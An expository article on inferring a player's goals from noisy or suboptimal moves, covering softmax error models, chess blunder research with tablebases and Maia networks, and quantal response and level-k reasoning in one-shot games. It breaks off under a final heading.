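# Noisy and irrational play in games, and what it means for inferring a player's intentions

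## Reading a player's goal from their moves

Goal recognition is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In a game, this means judging from a sequence of moves which of several possible goals a player is pursuing. Both people and computer programs do this. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, describe a software-controlled character in a real-time strategy game that keeps reassessing where the other players are heading.

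Players' mistakes make their goals harder to infer from their moves. A chess player who leaves a queen where the opponent can take it may have overlooked the capture, or may be letting a child win. The move is the same in both cases, so an observer inferring the goal needs some idea of how often a player who is trying to win would overlook such a capture.

### The parts of the problem

A recogniser is a person or program that infers a player's goal from observed moves. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) formally define its inputs: a model of the game (the starting position, the legal moves and their effects), a list of candidate goals, and a sequence of observed moves, possibly with gaps. Their definition assumes that the moves come from a plan for one of the listed goals, so the list always includes the player's goal. In a real game, that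 goal may be missing from the list. If the player wants a draw and the list contains only winning and losing, the recogniser will still divide its confidence between those two.

A goal is the outcome a player is trying to bring about, and a plan is a series of moves that leads to it. An intention is a goal together with the plan adopted to reach it. The philosophical essay *Conscious Intentions* uses a similar rough notion of a mental state that represents a goal and the means to it. Two chess players may both want to win while one intends a direct attack on the king and the other a slow endgame. In *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition programs, Masters and Vered (2021) argue for treating goal recognition and plan recognition as separate tasks, because identifying the plan arguably identifies the goal too, but identifying the goal does not always reveal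 the plan.

Optimal play means choosing, at every turn, a move that serves the goal at least as well as any other. Several moves may tie for best, and which moves are best depends on the goal. Masters and Vered found that "rational" is used more loosely, in some papers for fully optimal behaviour and in others for behaviour that merely takes costs into account. They also point out that a recogniser usually judges a player by its own estimate of costs. A player may take the long way round a monster because they think it is dangerous. Even if the recogniser knows the monster is harmless, the player may be playing perfectly well by their own estimate.

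Departures from optimal play can be noise or systematic errors. Noise is unpredictable variation in choice, such as a slip of the mouse, so the same player in the same position may move differently on another day. A systematic error, such as a habit of taking every pawn on offer whatever the danger, recurs in the same direction, and somebody who knows the player can predict it.

### From the likelihood of a move to the likelihood of a goal

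Bayes' rule connects two questions that are easy to run together: how likely this move is if the player has a certain goal, and how likely the goal is now that the player has made the move. For goals it reads

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is the prior, the probability the recogniser gave the goal before seeing any moves. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a player with this goal would make these moves. The recogniser multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 (shown by the sign ∝). The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal after the moves. A move changes these probabilities only if it is more likely under some goals than others, however good or bad the move is.

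The likelihood is hard to specify because neither the rules of the game, which determine the legal moves, nor calculation, which can show the best moves for a given goal, determines how often a real player with that goal picks the best move, the second best or a terrible one. The recogniser therefore needs an error model, an assumption about how a player with a given goal will choose, mistakes included. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines the probability that an agent adopts a plan by comparing the plan's efficiency with some baseline of rationality, ideally the optimal plan, which makes this dependence explicit. An error model is unavoidable, since assuming that players never err amounts to setting the error rate to zero.

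### The softmax rule

The usual error model makes better moves exponentially more likely than worse ones. When costs measure how bad a move is, this softmax rule reads

P(move | goal) = exp(−β × cost of move) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available moves.

The "cost of move" is the total cost of reaching the goal if the player makes this move now and minimizes cost afterwards. When the rationality parameter β is zero, the player picks at random, and as β grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the lowest-cost move. Many authors call this rule Boltzmann rationality.

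A player at a fork in the road is heading for either A or B. Going left makes the total cost 10 if the goal is A and 14 if it is B. Going right makes it 12 for A and 10 for B. Left is better by 2 for reaching A, and right is better by 4 for reaching B. The recogniser starts with equal priors on the two goals and sees the player go left.

With β at 1, a player heading for A goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88. A player heading for B does so with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), about 0.02. The posterior for A is the first number divided by the sum of both, about 0.98. The same sum with other values of β gives quite different answers:

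| Error model | P(left \| A) | P(left \| B) | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (random play) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Strictly optimal play | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The player, the roads and the step are the same in every row. At β = 0.2 the posterior stays low because a player this erratic who wanted B would still go left about three times in ten. A recogniser using β = 0.2 needs six such forks in a row, all pointing to A, to reach the posterior that one fork gives at β = 1. The prior also matters more at β = 0.2. If the prior on A were 0.1 instead of 0.5, one step left would raise the posterior to about 0.84 with β at 1, but only to 0.18 with β at 0.2.

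*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of the same form in a treasure-hunt game. One player can pay to watch another and guess which of three chests the other is after. The human players often watched a step or two longer than the model did. Ying and colleagues tentatively suggest that the players were allowing for the chance that the last move was a mistake.

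The value of β means little by itself. As *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, choice probabilities depend only on β times a difference in utility, so β changes with the unit of utility. If the costs at the fork are counted in half-units, so that 10 becomes 20, β = 0.5 gives the same probabilities that β = 1 gave before. Masters and Sardina describe values above 1 as penalising slight deviations from the best path and values between 0 and 1 as scepticism about the player's rationality. That is a fair guide only when the unit of cost stays the same.

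Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an argument for using exponentials rather than some other curve that favours good moves. The argument goes back to work by Luce in 1959. Suppose the odds between two moves depend only on the difference in their value, and not on which other moves are available. With three moves, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. The differences add while the odds multiply, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products.

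The condition is supposed to hold whatever else is on offer, but Pitis warns that it fails when options are similar or redundant. If a player chooses between two equally good roads, the softmax rule gives each a probability of one half. If the left road is then divided into two identical lanes, the rule gives each of the three options a third, so the probability of going left rises to two thirds even though the journey is the same. A recogniser for board games has this problem whenever several moves are effectively equivalent.

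Other error models lead to different inferences from the same move at the fork. Suppose the player takes the better road for their goal nine times in ten and otherwise tosses a coin. A player heading for A then goes left with probability 0.95 and a player heading for B with probability 0.05, so the posterior for A after a left turn is 0.95. Going left is a large mistake for someone who wants B, but the size of a mistake doesn't affect its probability under this rule, whereas the softmax rule makes large mistakes less likely than small ones.

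A single β also treats all error as noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, make this criticism of systems that learn from people's stated preferences, where a fixed β assumes uniform random error with no bias in any particular direction. The criticism applies fairly strongly to the run of six forks, because multiplying the six likelihoods assumes that each choice is independent. If the player wants B but has the map upside down, one misunderstanding causes all six wrong turns, and the recogniser has counted the same evidence six times.

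β can also end up absorbing whatever the list of goals leaves out. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. If the recogniser allows only one fixed goal, the best it can do is call her erratic and give her a low β. If goals can change along the way, or if she may have had an errand to finish first, the same path could come from someone quite efficient. A low β has a further drawback, which Baker and colleagues spell out: it fits most paths moderately well and none of them closely.

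### Assuming perfect play

A recogniser that assumes strictly optimal play gives probability zero to any move that is not among the best for a given goal. Left at the fork is never the best road to B, so one step left puts A at 1 and B at zero. B then stays at zero because every later likelihood is multiplied by that zero. If the player turns round and walks all the way to B, the recogniser rules out A too, since an optimal player heading for A would not have turned round, leaving no possible goal. The softmax recogniser with β at 1 gave odds of about 49 to 1 on A after the first step, and a single later step that favours B as strongly brings those odds back to even.

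Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, give an example of this kind called Noisy Walk. An agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations and reaches the one marked E, but not by a shortest path. The route fits no optimal plan for any of the six, so their earlier method, which required optimal plans, would have ruled them all out. The 2010 method instead computes a softmax-style likelihood from plan costs, and by the eleventh step E is the single most likely goal.

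Assuming perfect play was attractive for practical reasons. The likelihood of each move given a goal can be estimated from a large record of how people with known goals have behaved, but such a record is hard to collect and of little help in a maze or position that nobody has met before. Many earlier programs instead searched a library of plans, often written by hand, for the one that matched the observed behaviour. Assuming rationality avoids the need for either, as Baker and colleagues observe, because it generates predictions for new situations from general principles, and the recogniser needs only a way to compute good plans.

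*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) called the task "planning in reverse" and illustrated it with a puzzle. Six lettered blocks stand in one tower, and the player is rearranging them to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 actions. The recogniser sees three of the player's actions: lifting T off A, lifting R off E, and picking T up again. Planning software can calculate that a plan including those three actions, in that order, can still spell "tray" in 14 actions but needs more for the other two words. The recogniser therefore infers "tray" from three observations, without any data on how people stack blocks. The method works just as well on a puzzle nobody has played, as long as the player makes no mistakes. Softmax recognisers, which came later, keep most of this advantage because they use the same action counts and add only one number, which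 someone still has to choose.

### The player's errors and the recogniser's

Everything so far assumes that the recogniser's observations are correct, but a sensor may report a step that never happened or miss one that did. Meneguzzi and colleagues define suboptimal and noisy observations separately. A suboptimal sequence of observations comes from a plan that was worse than it could have been, while a noisy sequence contains at least one action that was not in the player's plan.

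Masters and Vered found "noise" used both for false observations and for real but imperfect behaviour, and they worry that researchers who have handled one will believe they have handled both. They would keep the word for false observations and call the rest "suboptimality". Ramírez and Geffner's Noisy Walk instead uses "noisy" for real behaviour, since the agent truly took that path. The definition of noise given above also concerns the player's choices, not faulty equipment.

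A player's error and an observer's error can be impossible to tell apart from a single report. When a perfectly optimal player reaches the fork and a camera confuses left with right one time in twenty, a report of "left" has probability 0.95 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. The posterior for A is then 0.95, the same as with a reliable camera and a player who tosses a coin one time in ten. Later observations can separate the two cases. A player who really went left must continue from the left road, whatever the goal, but if the camera was wrong, the next accurate sighting will show the player on the right road. This is easier in board games than in most settings, because the position shows what happened. An accurate record of an online chess game contains every move, so the player is the only source of error.

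## How often chess players go wrong, and where

Researchers can count millions of human mistakes in chess because online servers record every move and, in some positions, computers have established exactly which moves are mistakes.

### Mistakes in solved positions

With perfect play by both sides, every chess position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. For most positions nobody knows which, because there are too many continuations to check, but programmers have solved positions with only a few pieces left by working backwards. They start from every finished position, such as a checkmate, and find the positions from which a player can force that result in one move. Then they find the positions that lead to those, and continue until every position has a known result. The list of positions and their results is called an endgame tablebase.

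Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase covering every position with up to six pieces. This let them define a blunder exactly, as a move that worsens the result the player could have secured with perfect play by both sides. A blunder turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, since a player cannot blunder in them.

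They considered using a chess engine instead, a program that searches ahead and scores positions. Engines beat every human player and work in any position. But an engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to say whether choosing the lower-scored move is a mistake. The tablebase avoids this problem, though it ignores some things that players care about. A slow win counts as no worse than a quick one, and slipping from a win to a draw counts the same as slipping to a loss.

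Anderson and colleagues found 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and another 880,000 by the world's strongest players in international tournaments, all made in solved positions that were not yet lost.

### Dangerous positions and strong players

Suppose a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders. The fraction b/n is its blunder potential, the chance that somebody choosing at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that, and a simple formula fits roughly how much better. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

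P(blunder) = b / (c × (n − b) + b).

The best-fitting c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top-level events. In a position with 20 legal moves, 14 of them blunders, an amateur should therefore blunder with probability 14 / (15 × 6 + 14), or about 13%. For a player in a top-level event the same sum gives 14 / (100 × 6 + 14), or about 2%. Other positions with 20 legal moves give these rates:

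| Blunders among 20 moves | Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top-level events (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The formula is closely related to the softmax rule. If every sound move is worth one unit more than every blunder, c equals e^β, which makes β about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the top-level players. The match is only approximate, as Anderson and colleagues point out, because their formula treats all blunders alike, however serious.

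Chess ratings measure skill from results. The rating formula predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 0.91 points a game, counting a draw as half a point, and that a player rated 600 points above will score about 0.97. Yet among the amateurs, at any blunder potential, players rated 1800 blundered more often than players rated 1200 did at a potential 0.2 lower. The pattern in top-level events was similar. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

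The formula helps to explain this. When blunder potential rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio of bad moves to sound ones goes from 1 to 7/3, so the odds of a blunder more than double. The value of c would have to rise from 15 to 35 to cancel that, and 600 rating points evidently bring a smaller improvement. The stronger player still wins almost every game because small differences add up over many moves. Halving a blunder rate of 4% hardly matters on one move, but over forty moves it removes almost one blunder, which may decide the game. Ratings also reflect skill in openings and middlegames, which a six-piece tablebase does not cover.

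Anderson and colleagues compare the finding to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. A recogniser can make the same error. In a position where nine moves in ten are bad, a bad move is weak evidence of either low skill or a goal other than winning.

Stronger players do not blunder less in every position. Some endgame positions recur thousands of times in the amateur games, often enough to compare how players of different ratings handle the same position. In several common positions rating made no difference to how often players blundered, and in several others stronger players blundered more. In the examples Anderson and colleagues show of stronger players blundering more, the player has a forced win and can do no worse than draw, so giving up the win cannot lead to a better result. They leave the cause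 open. Perhaps the stronger players have learned a rule of thumb that fails there. An error model in which a higher rating always means fewer mistakes gets these positions wrong.

### Time pressure and long thinks

Anderson and colleagues studied the effect of time in amateur games that gave each player three minutes in total. The blunder rate was nearly flat while a player had more than about ten seconds left, then rose sharply. The danger of the position again mattered more than the clock. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Extra time helped stronger players proportionally more than weaker ones.

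In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) compared move quality under different levels of time pressure across whole games on Lichess, a free chess server. They used an engine to score how far each move fell short of the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. The average loss was 60 when players had more than half their starting time left and 136 when they had less than a twentieth.

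That comparison alone cannot show how much the clock matters, because positions reached late in a game may also be harder. Dziwniel and Lu therefore trained a network to predict human moves from the board and the clock, and then changed only the clock. Players who were nearly out of time blundered in 11.6% of positions, as judged by the engine, and the network blundered in 11.4%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network the same boards with plenty of time on the clock, its rate fell to 9.0%. The players never faced those boards with more time, so the drop is the network's estimate of how they would have played. If that estimate is right, most blunders in time trouble would have happened even with more time.

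Anderson and colleagues found that players who think longer about a move blunder more, even among players facing the same position with similar time left. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found a similar pattern in about 80,000 moves from tournament games between players rated at least 2500. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of finding the engine's first choice.

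Long thinks probably go with errors because players think longest when they do not know what to do, not because thinking causes errors. When Sunde and colleagues controlled for the complexity of the position, the gap between the best two moves, and the time remaining, the fall in move quality shrank to 1.6 points per minute of thought. Some of the fall remained, perhaps because an engine's measures of difficulty miss much of what people find hard. Among moves that took equally long, players chose slightly better when they had more time left on the clock, by about 0.6 points for every ten minutes. A bad move after a long think therefore suggests confusion more than a change of goal, though a player with an unusual goal may also need time to find the right move for it.

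### Predicting the mistakes

Knowing the position helps predict when chess players will blunder, which suggests that their errors are not mostly noise. Anderson and colleagues tested predictions on a set of decisions in which exactly half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, and adding the numbers of good and bad replies available to the opponent raised it to 75%. The players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time left alone gave 53%, and adding either to the position measures did not raise accuracy above 75%.

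When only one move was sound, players were more likely to miss it if their blunders were hard for the opponent to punish, presumably because such blunders are also hard to recognise. These figures show only that an outsider can often predict when players will make such mistakes. Later sections on shallow search and lapses of attention discuss why they make them.

People can also predict blunders, but less accurately than the program. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and picked the one in which they thought White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program on the same kind of task.

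Predicting which move a person will play is harder than predicting whether it will be a blunder. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) first tried predicting human moves with existing engines. Stockfish, a leading engine, chose the same move as the human player 33–41% of the time. Limiting how far ahead it searched made it play worse, but not like a weak human. For almost every level of player, the strongest version of Stockfish they tested was the best predictor. Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves.

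Their own program, Maia, uses a neural network similar to Leela's but trained on human games. The network gives each possible move in a position a probability, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the move the person actually made. Training ignores whether that move helps to win, so if players at some level usually fall for a trick, the network learns to make the same mistake. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from a different rating band. The versions matched 46–52% of human moves, and each did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

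They also trained a separate network to predict serious mistakes, defined as moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time on a set in which half the moves were mistakes. For common positions, another network predicted whether more than a tenth of players would go wrong, and it was right 76.9% of the time. The second task may be easier because pooling many players averages out some of the noise.

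*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also receives the seven previous positions and has a design better suited to the geometry of the board. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves in a test of 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the first Maia. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and everything after either player first has less than 30 seconds left.

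### The moves that the models miss

Maia-3 fails to match 42.9% of moves. That figure is not the share of human play that is noise, and especially not the share that is error.

Part of the remainder arises because researchers count a match only when the player chooses the network's single most likely move. If players choose evenly between two equally good moves, a perfect model will give each move a probability of one half and still miss half the time. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, criticise this measure for penalising natural variation between and within players.

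Another part comes from information the network lacks. The main evidence is how much accuracy improves when researchers supply it:

- Recent moves help, since players follow plans. They added about 3 points to the first Maia. *Otter* (2026) reports 47.6% for a network that sees only the position and 55.2% for the full version, which also uses the clock and the history of the game.
- The clock helps most when it matters most. In Dziwniel and Lu's comparison of two otherwise matched networks, it added 0.7 points overall and 2.5 points when players were nearly out of time.
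- Personal habits are predictable too. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), tuning a network to one player's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points over the best general Maia for that player.

These gains overlap, so they can't simply be added together and subtracted from 42.9. But they show that what seems to be noise under one model may be a regular habit that a model with more information can predict. To measure noise directly, a researcher would need the same player to face the same position many times in the same circumstances, without remembering the earlier occasions, but most middlegame positions occur only once.

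The matched 57.1% also includes mistakes. Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, but the first Maia still predicted large errors better than nearly every version of Leela did, so some of its correct predictions were of mistakes.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) offers a different way to separate shared errors from individual ones. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games by players below a certain rating, then made each network play its most likely move almost every time. This works like a majority vote. If one player in ten makes a particular blunder and the others find the right move, the network plays the right move, but it repeats a mistake that most of the players make. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, so many of those players' errors must have been individual. A network trained on players rated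 up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in that group's moves.

A neural network can make predictable mistakes even when it isn't missing information. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. They then retrained only the network's last layer, with a separate version for each concept, and the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

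So Maia-2 at a low rating had the information needed for a better move but blundered because it used that information differently. This supports treating a weak player's errors as a distinct pattern rather than as strong play with random slips. It cannot show that a human beginner notices the threatened queen. Maia-2 was trained on games by players of every level, so it may represent things a beginner has never learned, and Jiao and colleagues chose positions where it succeeds at higher rating settings.

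### Mistakes depend on the goal

The tablebase definition of a blunder assumes that the player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and that both sides will play perfectly from then on. If either assumption is false, a move that the definition counts as a blunder can be a good one.

A player in a drawn position might have a choice between a quiet move that keeps the draw and a trap that loses against perfect play. The tablebase classes the trap as a blunder whoever the opponent is. Suppose the trap leaves the opponent with 20 legal moves, of which one wins and 19 lose. Using the formula with c = 15, an amateur opponent goes wrong with probability 19 / (15 + 19), or 56%. If nobody errs after that, the trap scores 0.56 points on average and the quiet move 0.5, so setting the trap is right for a player who wants the best average score. Against an opponent from a top-level event, the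 trap works with probability 19 / (100 + 19), or 16%, which makes it a poor choice.

Some positions are harder for one side than the other. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that an engine scores within a tenth of a pawn of equal. After adjusting for players' ratings, Park found that human results typically leaned to one side by about two percentage points, and the lean reappeared among separate groups of accounts. Players choose their openings, so the lean may partly reflect who plays each opening.

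The best move also depends on the mistakes a player is likely to make later. In *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), Maia and a similarly strong version of Leela played as a team, and a third program chose between their moves when they disagreed. The team's average score was at most 0.50 when a powerful engine chose, but 0.54 when the choice was made by a program that had learned only from the team's results. The engine's evaluations assumed that the rest of the game would be played at its own strength, but Maia and Leela had to play it. Similarly, a beginner may be right to avoid a winning line that they would probably misplay.

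Which moves count as mistakes also depends on the player's goal. Suppose a player needs only a draw to win a tournament and has a position with 20 legal moves, of which 2 keep a forced win, 12 lead to a draw and 6 lose. If the goal is to win the game, 18 moves are mistakes and the blunder potential is 0.9. If a draw is enough, only the 6 losing moves are mistakes and the blunder potential is 0.3.

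Now suppose the player makes one of the 12 drawing moves. With c = 15, the probability of this is 12/48, or 0.25, for someone who wanted to win and 180/216, or 0.83, for someone content with a draw. Given equal priors, a recogniser should assign a posterior probability of 0.77 to "content with a draw", or 0.94 if c = 100. The same move is better evidence of a strong player's goal, because a strong player would seldom make it by accident.

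A parent who wants a child to win prefers losing to drawing and drawing to winning. Moves that throw the game away are sound, and accidentally giving checkmate is the worst mistake. Reaching a theoretically lost position may not be enough, since the child still has to find the winning moves. If the child must not notice that the parent is losing on purpose, the parent also needs losing moves that look natural. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) observes that whether a move "superficially looks good" depends on how people see chess and cannot be determined from the rules.

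The Maia models would be a poor guide to this parent's intentions. They learned from rated games, in which nearly everyone was presumably trying to win, so they estimate how likely a move is for a player with that goal. To tell the parent's generosity from an ordinary blunder, a recogniser would also need to know how likely the move is for someone who wants to lose, and the models don't estimate that.

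## Random choice and shallow reasoning in one-shot games

Chess is too large for anyone to work out in full, so even careful players make mistakes. Economists study much smaller games, in which two people see a table of every payoff and each choose once, at the same time. People depart from optimal play in these games too, and because the experimenter sets the payoffs, anyone can calculate how much a mistake lowers a player's payoff.

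The small games are hard because each player's best choice depends on what the other does. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, point out that this solution assumes players choose without error and have correct beliefs about one another.

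### Trembles, quantal response and level-k reasoning

A player who trembles makes the best choice most of the time but occasionally picks at random. Every mistake is equally likely, however much it lowers the player's payoff. Game theorists introduced trembles to check whether an equilibrium would still hold if there were a tiny chance of somebody making a mistake, and experimenters later estimated how often people tremble.

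In quantal response models, players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. Choice probabilities usually come from applying the softmax rule to each option's expected payoff. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, players also expect the others to err and correctly predict how often, so the theory keeps the standard assumption of correct beliefs while allowing errors in choice.

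Level-k models instead drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks the best reply, a level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the pure form of the theory, players above level 0 choose without noise, so their errors are systematic. Researchers often combine level-k reasoning with quantal response. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer show in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* that a well-known model of the level-k type is a special case of quantal response in which players underestimate how well others respond to payoffs.

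Goeree and Holt's experiment with the "traveler's dilemma" illustrates all three ideas. Two players each claim a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed more also pays a penalty to the other. Each player would like to claim one cent less than the other, and this undercutting leads down to 180, the only equilibrium for any penalty above one cent. Fifty students played once with a penalty of 180 cents and once with a penalty of 5, with other games in between. With the large penalty, nearly 80% chose the equilibrium and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about as many claimed 300 and the average was 280.

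Quantal response can explain the difference, but rare trembles can't, because they leave the equilibrium at 180 in both versions. If the other player names 300, the best reply is 299, and naming 300 instead costs 179 cents with the large penalty but only 4 with the small one. Once players expect high claims from others, making one becomes nearly the best reply, so the errors reinforce each other.

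Level-k reasoning leads to a similar result. The best claim against somebody choosing at random is 180 with the large penalty and 290 or 291 with the small one. A player would need more than a hundred further steps of reasoning to get from 290 or 291 down to 180. A level-1 player would not claim exactly 300, but claiming 300 instead of 290 costs that player less than half a cent on average, so a little noise would produce claims of 300.

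Goeree and Holt also tested whether people expect others to make mistakes that cost them little. The first player could take a safe payoff or leave the decision to a second player, who chose between an option that was better for both and one that was worse for both. When the worse option would cost the second player only 2 cents, most first players took the safe payoff. When it would cost more, most trusted the second player, and no second player chose the worse option. When the payoffs were five times as large but the cost was still 2 cents, the first player took the safe payoff in 80% of pairs.

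### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Goeree and Holt's basic version has these payoffs in cents, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

A predictable player will lose, so in equilibrium both players randomise. If the row player chooses Top with probability q, the column player expects 40q + 80(1 − q) from Left and 80q + 40(1 − q) from Right. If one expected payoff were larger, the column player would always choose that action and become predictable. The two must therefore be equal, which happens only when q is one half.

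Now raise the row player's payoff for Top and Left from 80 to 320. Top looks much more attractive, but the equilibrium value of q doesn't move, because the calculation used only the column player's payoffs, and those are the same as before. The column player's mix has to change instead. Left must become rare enough, at one choice in eight, to make the row player indifferent between Top and Bottom. Goeree and Holt ran the basic game, the version with 320 and a version with 44, each with 25 players in each role:

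| Row player's payoff for Top and Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The row players followed their own payoffs, and the column players apparently anticipated this. Equilibrium describes the row players' choices well only in the symmetric game, and Goeree and Holt attribute that match to coincidence.

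The 24 row players who chose Top were making the best choice against the column players they faced. Those column players chose Left 16% of the time, so Top was worth 84.8 cents on average and Bottom 73.6. A recogniser that treated every departure from equilibrium as an error would wrongly classify these 24 choices as mistakes.

Quantal response explains the direction of the change. At any given mix by the column player, raising the payoff to 320 makes Top better, so row players choose it more often. Column players respond by moving towards Right, but they do so imperfectly, and Top keeps some of its advantage. Suppose both sides follow the softmax rule with β at 0.03, counting in cents. The equilibrium is then about 85% Top and 70% Right, and each figure supports the other:

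- If the column player goes Left 30% of the time, Top is worth about 57 cents more than Bottom. The softmax rule turns that into 1/(1 + e^(−0.03 × 57)), or 85% Top.
- If the row player chooses Top 85% of the time, Right is worth about 28 cents more than Left, which gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.03 × 28)), or 70% Right.

The size of the change is harder to explain. If both players have the same β, quantal response predicts at most about 85% Top in the game with 320 and at least about 35% in the game with 44, where only 8% of row players chose Top. It fits these data closely only if the two roles have different error rates.

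Level-k reasoning also correctly predicts the direction of the choices. A level-1 row player, expecting Left and Right equally often, picks Top when it can pay 320 and Bottom when Top can pay only 44. A level-2 column player anticipates this and picks the reply that was more common in the data. Level-1 column players are indifferent, so a mixture of the two levels would produce column choices like those observed. We can't tell from these three games alone whether the players were noisy, shallow or both.

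More experience weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Ochs with a similar asymmetric game, in which row players still favoured Top after as many as 50 rounds. When other players repeated the games in the table ten times, the pattern was the same but less pronounced.

### What 93,460 choices show

Researchers chose matching pennies and the traveler's dilemma partly because equilibrium looks odd in them, so these games may exaggerate how badly equilibrium predicts play in general. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) instead used computer-generated games. Each game gave both players two options, with whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. There were 1,208 games, or 2,416 counting each once from each player's side. A total of 4,673 people in the United States each played 20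 games, making 93,460 choices. Players faced a new game and a new opponent each time and learned no results until the end, so the data show how people approach a game for the first time.

Zhu and colleagues scored each theory by its completeness, on a scale where random choice scores 0% and a neural network trained on the same kind of data scores 100%. The network takes the eight payoffs as input and predicts the share of people who will choose each option, without any theory of how they reason. A theory with a completeness of 50% improves on random choice by half as much as the network does. The network's accuracy is an estimate of the best anyone could do at predicting choices from the payoffs, though a better network might raise it.

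| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with softmax noise and risk aversion, the same in every game | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning with risk aversion, and noise that varies from game to game | 96% |
| The same, with depth of reasoning also varying from game to game | 97% |

Risk aversion here means preferring a safer payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff. In the last two models, a neural network takes the payoffs as input and sets the amount of noise in the player's own choice and in what the player expects of the opponent. The rest of the model keeps its usual form, so researchers can still see what the network has learned.

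Equilibrium scores so low partly because it often predicts that everyone will make the same choice. If it predicts that everyone will choose A and 70% do, it is off by 30 percentage points, while a coin toss is off by only 20. Adding noise corrects much of this error, even if the theory's account of people's reasoning stays crude. The scores also measure predictions about groups, so a model can predict exactly that 70% of people will choose A without being able to predict which people will.

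The study excluded all games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies, so its results don't show how well these models would perform when players need to be unpredictable.

### Noise that depends on the game

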